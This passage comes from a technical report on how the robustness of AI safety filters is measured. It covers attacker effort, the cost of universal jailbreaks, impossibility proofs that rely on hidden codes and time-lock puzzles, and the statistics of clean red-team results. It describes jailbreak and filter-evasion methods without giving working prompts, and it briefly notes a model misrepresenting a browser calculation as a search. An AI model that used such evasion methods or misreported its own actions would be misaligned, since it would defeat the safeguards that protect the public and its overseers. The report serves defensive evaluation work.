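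A hypothetical assume-guarantee claim could combine these conditions: "If the agent has only a browser, cannot log in or pay, reads only public web pages and takes at most 50 actions, then a third party with 15 attempts can hijack it in at most 2% of test scenarios." If a customer connects the agent to an email account, the claim no longer applies, even though the model and its filter have not changed.

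## How much effort an attacker is assumed to spend

A filter that stops someone with 15 attempts may fail against someone with 15,000. Any claim about a filter therefore needs to state how much effort the attacker is assumed to put in.

Calling a filter "robust" means almost nothing without stating how much effort the attacker is assumed to spend. Nearly every filter is robust against a person who types one plain request and gives up. A person with unlimited attempts will eventually find any flaw the filter has, since they could in principle send every prompt the model accepts.

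| Part of the budget | What a claim should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Number of people, and hours for each | A hundred people with 20 hours each may all miss a jailbreak that takes one person 50 hours to develop |
| Queries | Total number, and any limit per account | Small chances of success add up |
| Money | Prizes, wages and computing power | Money buys more of most other parts |
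| Skill | Novices, experienced users or specialists | Specialists need far fewer attempts |
| Knowledge of the filter | Whether attackers know its design and learn why attempts failed | Feedback makes the next attempt better |
| Access | Chat, programming interface, fine-tuning or open weights | Access determines which safeguards the attacker faces |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on one's own examples. A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers that make it up and run it themselves.

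Attackers can partly replace one of these resources with another. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a tool like that can presumably use computing power in place of some skill.

### Small chances and many attempts

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

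1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Someone with 1,000 independent attempts would probably get past a filter that lets through 0.1% of attempts, even though that filter would look excellent in a test with one attempt per request.

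This formula can be badly wrong because real attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. Independent attempts would have raised that to 38% after ten and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If half of all requests have a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%, but more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

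Repeating the same request may achieve little. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sent four models 360 harmful requests ten times each, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

An attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because the chance of success per attempt, p, rises with each attempt. The developer also learns from failed attempts and may close the account, which limits the number of attempts, k. Developers should therefore measure the success rate at several values of k instead of calculating it from the rate for a single attempt.

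### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures a filter's strength by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because an expert could exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

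The fortyfold difference is large, but two tests do not establish a trend. The better filter added hours of work for an expert team but did not prevent access. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers extracted with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute's newer results also show experts succeeding within hours. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours for cyber misuse are not directly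 comparable to the seven for biological misuse, so the lower figure does not mean that filters got worse.

Results also vary by developer. The institute found that some models could be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, while others released at about the same time took specialists many hours. The institute and Davies, who leads its red team, both attribute this mostly to developers' effort.

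More capable models are not reliably better protected. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with capability statistically accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. This result comes from a fixed collection of attacks on AI agents, so it may not apply when experts develop a new attack for each model.

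Access can matter more than any other part of the attacker's budget. On a company's own servers, the developer can run classifiers around the model, limit attempts and fix weaknesses. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the classifiers and remove its trained refusals with little effort, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. The institute found that attacks on these models were much faster than attacks on well-defended closed models. It also warns that fine-tuning access can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. A miss rate measured through a chat interface therefore does not apply to a downloadable version of the same model.

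There is early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills. That protection would not depend on a separate filter, but the institute says it is unclear how precise and effective it can be.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filter and estimates that 183 actively took part. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic told them how the system was built. A language model graded the answers they obtained against lists of key points from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. For most of the programme, participants could revise a submission once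 after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and summarises this as "over 3,000 hours". The estimate averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 participants. The result is therefore good evidence about many people working for a few days, but weaker evidence about one person working for months.

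The tested filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which Anthropic acknowledges was impractical. An improved version had fewer false alarms and let through fewer of the attacks collected during the programme, but participants had not designed those attacks to get past the new version.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and did not count the report against the classifier. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a claim about a product should cover such failures because attackers can exploit them.

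Cunningham and colleagues used a similar procedure on four later systems, with eight questions and maximum prizes between $25,000 and $35,000. They call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight. They compare the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, because some were tested more than others.

| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Exact 95% interval |
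|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals treat the findings as independent, rare events. For the first system, testers would have a 2.5% chance of making 13 or more findings if the true rate were 0.010, and a 2.5% chance of making 13 or fewer if it were 0.032.

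The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the two intervals overlap almost completely. If the systems were equally strong and 15 findings fell at random among their combined 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would receive two or fewer about 25% of the time. The counts are therefore compatible with a large improvement, a small one or none.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a participant who finds one successful attack may quickly find several related ones.

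Other evidence does favour the exchange classifier. Testers found four attacks that got passing answers to all eight questions from the older system, and estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The difference is encouraging, but a single case is weak evidence of how long the next attacker would need.

The comparisons also involved changes other than the filter. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4, and the final one protected Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the questions and gave larger rewards for attacks that worked on more questions. They think the change of model between the first two systems made little difference because, in the earlier research, robustness had depended mainly on the classifiers.

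Skill was the most important difference between budgets. Bounty participants made only five high-risk findings in 569,000 queries to the intermediate system with two exchange classifiers, but outside experts broke it. The paper does not report a similar attempt on the final system. That system had the best result of the four, with one high-risk finding in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the result applies only to bounty participants.

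### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, expresses attackers' effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. They also tested 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains.

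Their simplest measure divides the money spent on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,200, if one exists.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first. In simplified form, it is

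cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × r

Here c is the price of one query. The attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, then runs the promising share s of combinations on a full test of 103. The attacker tries n combinations on average before one passes, and r corrects for near-duplicates. Finding one of ten successful combinations takes longer if all ten are small variations on one idea than if they are unrelated.

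Suppose a query costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations look promising, and n is 50. Each combination needs 17.5 queries on average, so the search costs about $44. If r is 1.5, the estimate rises to about $66.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the average cost of cyber misuse of Grok 4.5 at $24 and presents cyber misuse as the model's weakest domain. By the fuller estimate, cyber misuse costs $206, more than any other domain in which the random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok. The announcement also states that a $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain, but the full report records no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

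Skill greatly increased the attacker's chances. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that the red-teamer chose (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46.2%. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for the other two models.

Timm and colleagues use the dollar figures mainly to compare models. Without the quick first test, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini, but the ranking stays the same. The figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

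The toolkit's major limit is that it does not adapt its attacks to a model's responses. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with it, although the UK AI Security Institute had developed one for that model in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, and so may the attackers' methods. The institute had also found a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single cyber questions within a few hours. A cost above $14,200 therefore applies to one kind of search, and a skilled attacker using another method might spend much less.

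Some developers search on a far larger scale. OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automatically finding universal jailbreaks for its GPT-5.6 models. That is about 80 years on one chip, or about $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. But computing time alone does not describe an attacker's budget, because a better search method could find more jailbreaks in fewer hours.

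### When a jailbreak counts as universal

The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak also depends on what counts as one.

| Source | Share of requests | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: definition | The "vast majority" in a domain | Highly detailed and specific |
| Anthropic, 2025: main test | All ten | At least half the unprotected model's score |
| Cunningham and colleagues: definition | A majority | Not fixed in the definition |
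| Cunningham and colleagues: main test of the final system | All eight | At least half the unprotected model's score |
| Timm and colleagues | At least 75% of 72 | Relevant, compliant, and at least half of the listed harmful content |
| UK AI Security Institute | A range of malicious requests | Accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards |

The definition of a universal jailbreak can change the headline result. In the 2025 programme, nine reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. If passing a majority of the questions had counted as universal, Anthropic would have had to report at least nine universal jailbreaks instead of none.

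Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its stricter test. It found that many high-scoring attacks had exploited the grading, and that their answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. When it required answers to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

Still, requiring success on every question makes the result depend on the hardest one. In the same programme, more than 30 reports had a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four had one to the hardest. A developer could make its filter look stronger by adding one question that the filter almost always blocks, even if attackers didn't need the answer.

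A jailbreak can also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A test that checks only whether an answer is detailed would miss this loss. Timm and colleagues did not check accuracy directly, but they cite research suggesting that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

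Errors in grading can shift the threshold as well. Compared with human judgements, Timm and colleagues' automated graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreak attempts and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates applied equally to every attack, one that really worked on a share x of requests would have a measured success rate of

0.764x + 0.023 × (1 − x)

To reach a measured 75%, an attack would have to actually work on about 98% of requests. In biology, the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The errors must be less uniform than this calculation assumes, because the researchers found universal jailbreaks for explosives, which the average error there would also have ruled out. Still, the calculation is a good reason to be cautious about the finding that neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal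 jailbreak for biology in the random search.

### Mathematical limits on filters

Several researchers have proved that certain perfect filters cannot exist. Only one of the four main results below depends on the filter having less computing power than its model, although people sometimes summarise these results as showing that any such filter must fail.

| Result | What cannot exist | Main assumptions | Filter's computing power |
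|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, on programs | A filter that correctly judges the behaviour of every program | Programs and memory have no size limit | Any |
| Glukhov and colleagues, on codes | An output filter that correctly allows some texts and blocks others | The user may know a secret code that the model can apply | Any |
| Ball and colleagues, on prompts | A filter that recognises harmful prompts to a specially built model | Certain cryptographic puzzles exist, and the filter cannot see inside the model | Much less than the model's |
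| Ball and colleagues, on outputs | A filter that recognises the harmful outputs of a specially built model | The same puzzles exist, and harm is hard to judge | Can be more than the model's |

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being harmful. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory. But it adds that checking what a program does is also difficult in practice, and gives malware and virus detection as prime examples.

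The second result applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a model can produce only four texts, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. If the user and the model share a code that swaps A and D, the user who receives A can read it as D. A filter without access to the code cannot rule this out. The same applies to B and C, so the filter has to block all four texts or allow all four.

This argument assumes that the filter must block any text the user might be able to decode into something forbidden. It also assumes that the model applies the code correctly, though Glukhov and colleagues note that language models often make mistakes. An exchange classifier may be able to find the code in the user's request, which the proof about outputs does not cover. Glukhov and colleagues reply that judging instructions in a request can lead back to the problem of judging programs.

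*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles to hide harmful requests in prompts. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. If a model has enough time to open the puzzle and its filter does not, the filter cannot distinguish the harmful prompt from an innocent one.

Guard classifiers usually run much faster than the models they protect, so that assumption is realistic. But the proof shows only that some model with this weakness exists, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also covers only filters that check prompts without seeing inside the model, so it does not apply to probes or to classifiers that recognise harmful answers.

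Ball and colleagues' result on outputs covers filters that run longer than the model itself, but it concerns cases where nobody can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, such as a complex business plan with a damaging side effect. They point out that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Clear instructions for a known weapon are closer to this easy case, provided the filter can read them.

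Ball and colleagues defend their artificial examples by noting that seemingly contrived weaknesses in computer security have later led to real thefts. That is a good reason to take the proofs seriously, but the proofs do not estimate how much work an attacker would need to get past any existing filter.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) formalizes the gap between perfect and useful filters for a model that can produce any finite text. A filter can enforce a rule on such a model without error only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many errors.

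A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. If it misjudged exactly one text of each length, it would get only one wrong among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 zeros and ones. Amer and colleagues therefore stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. They recommend replacing a promise that a system will "never" produce something with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The adversary matters because attackers look for the rare errors.

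## What a clean test result allows a developer to say

A developer who stops promising "never" and states a tolerated miss rate still has to show that the filter meets that rate. The best possible test result is a clean one, in which the filter stops every harmful request in the test. Even then, the filter may miss harmful requests that the testers didn't try.

### The rule of three

If a filter has a miss rate of p, the chance that it stops all n requests in a test is (1 − p)^n, provided the trials are independent. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

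(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

A developer needs 299 clean trials to put a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the miss rate. A single miss in those trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

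The 95% confidence level means that a filter with a 1% miss rate would pass all 299 trials only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this filter's miss rate is below 1%, which also depends on how likely such a low miss rate was before the test.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes that starting belief into account by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the miss rate is high (p₁), and under the other it is acceptable (p₀). A clean result multiplies the odds of the high rate by the likelihood ratio

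Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur usually sets p₀ to half of p₁, because a halved risk is a common claim in safety reports. The table applies this to 520 clean trials, the size of the public test set AdvBench, for someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely.

| Miss rates compared | Λ | Probability of the higher rate after the test |
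|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean result is good evidence against a miss rate of 1 in 100 requests, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000. A filter with the lower rate would still pass the whole test 59% of the time.

Kaur turns this into a ladder of claims. The table gives the number of clean trials that each claim requires.

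| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The miss rate has some 95% upper limit | Any | Any | Any | Any |
| The odds of this rate, against half of it, have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A filter with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
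| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How strong the claim should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe. Those odds have to fall a hundredfold before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean trials if an unsafe system fails 1 in 100 trials, and over 92,000 if it fails 1 in 10,000.

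Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can shift belief within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a miss rate below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The budget of 100,000 is an assumption, and some developers can exceed it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A million independent trials would lower the limit to about 1 in 720,000. But Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still probably not appear.

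For rare failures, one miss is far more informative than a clean result. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a single miss in 520 trials provides about 26 times as much evidence as no misses. At 1 in 100, Kaur finds that the clean result is the stronger evidence. Both results then favour the lower rate, because a filter with a 1% miss rate would usually miss about five of the 520 requests.

### Tests that cannot tell good filters from bad ones

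To cover red-teaming as well as fixed lists of prompts, Kaur replaces the two miss rates with the chances that a testing procedure defeats a bad filter (q₁) and an acceptable one (q₀). These are Kaur's illustrative values for a whole red-teaming campaign:

| Chance of defeating a bad filter | Chance of defeating an acceptable filter | Λ after one clean campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
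| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

The third procedure provides no evidence of whether a filter is good. If expert testers defeat nine in ten good filters and nine in ten bad ones, their failure to defeat this one is surprising, but equally surprising whether it is good or bad. A very weak test has the same problem. If every current filter blocks a list of old jailbreaks, good and bad filters both have almost no chance of failing the test, so a clean result does not distinguish between them.

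Developers can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a system they know to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often have such a system but almost never report the result. q₀ is harder to estimate because doing so requires a filter that everyone accepts as good enough. The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, so the hours its experts needed are more informative than their success.

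What counts as one trial also matters. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the response to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial, because the prompts are not independent. By that standard, Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme was closer to 183 trials, one for each active participant, than to thousands.

### From clean steps to a whole task

A clean result for single steps can support very different claims about a long task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Testers start the agent at each step in turn and record whether it succeeds.

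In one example the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten trials at each. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of four successes in a row is then at most about 0.006%, which corresponds to 8.8% per step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, 169 attempts at single steps contain 166 places where a run of four could end. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

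166 × 0.00006 ≈ 1%

If the agent instead keeps the steps it has completed, the same 40 clean trials support a 1% limit for only 10 attempts. A developer could therefore strengthen the claim by ending the session whenever the filter blocks something, provided the attacker cannot save the intermediate results. The calculation also assumes that no step is easier in real use than in the test, which the test cannot show.

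### What the arithmetic assumes

Test prompts are often not independent, because many test sets contain families of similar prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from about 0.6% to 2%. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a test set's coverage by the safety-related patterns that its prompts activate inside the model. By this measure, rewordings of the same request barely increase coverage.

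The developer must also decide in advance when to stop testing. If the true miss rate is 1%, each batch of 299 trials has a 5% chance of being clean. A developer who runs ten batches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and could then report only that one.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit on the chance that the next session reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Because the limit concerns new kinds of failure, it suits a developer who fixes failures as they appear, and it stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested the method on records of real coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. Showing that the chance was below 10% took 3,045 labelled sessions on average. When a cheap automated labeller did most of the labelling,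 the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

A result can also look clean because an automated judge has missed the harm. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. If a judge recognises a share s of harmful answers and is equally likely to miss any of them, the upper limit rises to about 3/(ns).

| Judge | Harmful answers recognised | Upper limit after 299 "clean" trials |
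|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 17% |

The last three are small, general-purpose models from 2024, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so current judges may do much better. But even with the graders that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard, which missed 23.6% of successful jailbreak attempts, a developer would need about 391 trials instead of 299 to support a 1% limit.

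The test inputs also have to resemble those in use. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a clean test puts no limit on the miss rate in use, since all the misses could be on inputs that the test rarely includes. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 translated prompts in five other languages. The English result alone would have supported an upper limit of about 4% on the rate of unsafe answers, but the rate in the other languages was 9.3%. An automated judge labelled the answers, so some of the 35 may be mislabelled.

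Williams and colleagues had new models answer conversations that users had held with earlier ones, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in this test with the rates after release. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the test correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

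The predicted rates were less reliable. One kind of deception, in which the model used a browser as a calculator but presented this as a search, was 21 times as common after release as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. The method also works better for ordinary use than for attacks, because attackers may send requests unlike any in past traffic.

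### Comparing success rates from different tests

Developers and researchers often compare attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are meaningless. Comparing two rates is meaningful only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the tests measure it accurately.

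One study reported that its own jailbreak method worked on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, but its own method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an old Llama model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. Another study had reported 31% for the same model with one try per request. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

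A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all requests to each system. On the first, the judge correctly counts 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it correctly counts 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much worse, although both are equally vulnerable to the attack and the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

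Such errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

A fair comparison of two systems needs the same requests, the same number of tries and a judge whose errors the testers have measured separately on each system. It also needs many more trials than establishing an upper limit does. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Few researchers check whether a difference could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

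### The problem of combinations

Suppose a developer wants to claim a miss rate below 1% for every combination of ten languages, three modalities, five categories of harm and four kinds of use. There are 10 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 600 combinations, or cells. Each cell needs 299 clean trials, for a total of 179,400.

Existing test sets are far smaller. MultiJail, which Zhang and colleagues used, has 3,150 text prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. That is about 17 prompts for each combination of language and category, so a clean result in one combination would support an upper limit of about 16% on the failure rate there.

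Even 179,400 trials are too few if the developer wants 95% confidence that all 600 limits hold at once. If every cell had a true miss rate of 1%, about 30 cells would show no misses by luck. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error by 600, which raises the requirement to 935 trials per cell, or 561,000 in total.

Good filters would also fail this test. If the true miss rate were 0.1% in every cell, a tenth of the claimed 1% limit, about 155 of the 600 cells would still have at least one miss in 299 trials. The developer would then need more trials in those cells to support the limit.

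These numbers are large but feasible for automated prompts. At an assumed 5 cents each, 179,400 queries would cost about $9,000, though writing realistic prompts and checking the answers would cost much more. Expert red-teaming on this scale is impractical, because it would take almost 1.8 million hours if each trial were a ten-hour campaign.

### Ways to test fewer cells

Pooling the cells requires the fewest trials. If the developer assumes that the miss rate is the same in every cell, 299 clean trials spread over all 600 cells are enough, or about one for every two cells. The claim then depends on that assumption. If the filter missed everything in one cell and nothing elsewhere, 299 randomly chosen trials would still all be clean 61% of the time.

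A more cautious kind of pooling lets cells differ but assumes that they resemble each other. For example, a statistical model might give each language, modality, harm and use its own effect and add these up, which takes 19 numbers instead of 600. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends considering related models, which often give more precise estimates than simple averages but need more assumptions about the data.

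An additive model cannot detect failures that occur only in a particular combination, such as spoken Swahili in an agent's task. The pairs of harmless text and harmless images in the SIUO dataset show that combinations can matter. Clean results make the problem worse, because if no cell has any misses, the data contain almost no information about how much the cells differ. The model's estimates then depend largely on its designer's assumptions.

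Developers can instead concentrate on the cells they expect to be worst. Testing 20 of them takes 5,980 trials, and if the worst cell is among them, the limit holds for all 600. But they may guess wrong. The Grok models, for example, gave more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali, although people had long expected refusals to be weakest in languages with little training data.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that letting early results decide where to test next gave more accurate estimates from small test budgets than spreading the tests evenly. A cell can also hide a prompt that the model almost never handles safely, and an attacker needs only that prompt. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful prompts, the paper found a 90% probability that the tested model handled at least one prompt safely less than 2% of the time.

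If the developer also wants an average rate for ordinary traffic, the extra tests in suspicious cells distort it. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each cell's results by its share of real use. This requires knowing those shares, and it does not produce a miss rate for attackers, who choose their own cells.

The remaining option is to narrow the claim. A developer who promises a miss rate below 1% only for English text in an ordinary chat must test five cells, one for each category of harm, which takes 1,495 clean trials in total. The narrower claim relies on the fewest assumptions but leaves most customers without a figure for their own use. It also does not stop an attacker from switching to another language or sending an image, unless the developer blocks requests outside the tested cells or passes them to a weaker model.

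## How developers document the conditions, and what a full statement contains

A narrow claim is useful only if readers can find out where it stops applying. Developers make most of their claims about filters in system cards. Two groups of researchers have gone through some of these cards claim by claim.

### Claims in system cards

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) treated the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications and tested the models against them, a method they call LEST. For each claim about self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, or bias, they searched SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful prompts, for prompts that would test it. In the table, a "refusal claim" is one that a harmful answer would be evidence against.

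| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims in the two cards | 56 |
| Claims that outsiders can test by sending prompts | 29 |
| Testable claims with a relevant prompt in SORRY-Bench | 17 |
| Testable claims that are refusal claims | 11 |
| Refusal claims with a relevant prompt in SORRY-Bench | 9 |
| Refusal claims with at least one confirmed failure | 6 |

Outsiders could not test 27 of the claims, nearly half. Eighteen of these concerned internal behaviour or test procedures that users cannot observe, and six concerned one component, such as a guardrail, in isolation. No prompt could settle the other three. These claims may well be true, but customers have to take the developer's word for them. Another 12 claims were testable, but SORRY-Bench has no relevant prompts for them, although it covers the same subjects.

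Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then had software reword the prompts in 1,836 ways and sent the results to both models. Three guard classifiers voted on each response and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but seemed to comply with a reworded one. Three researchers checked these cases and confirmed only 19.

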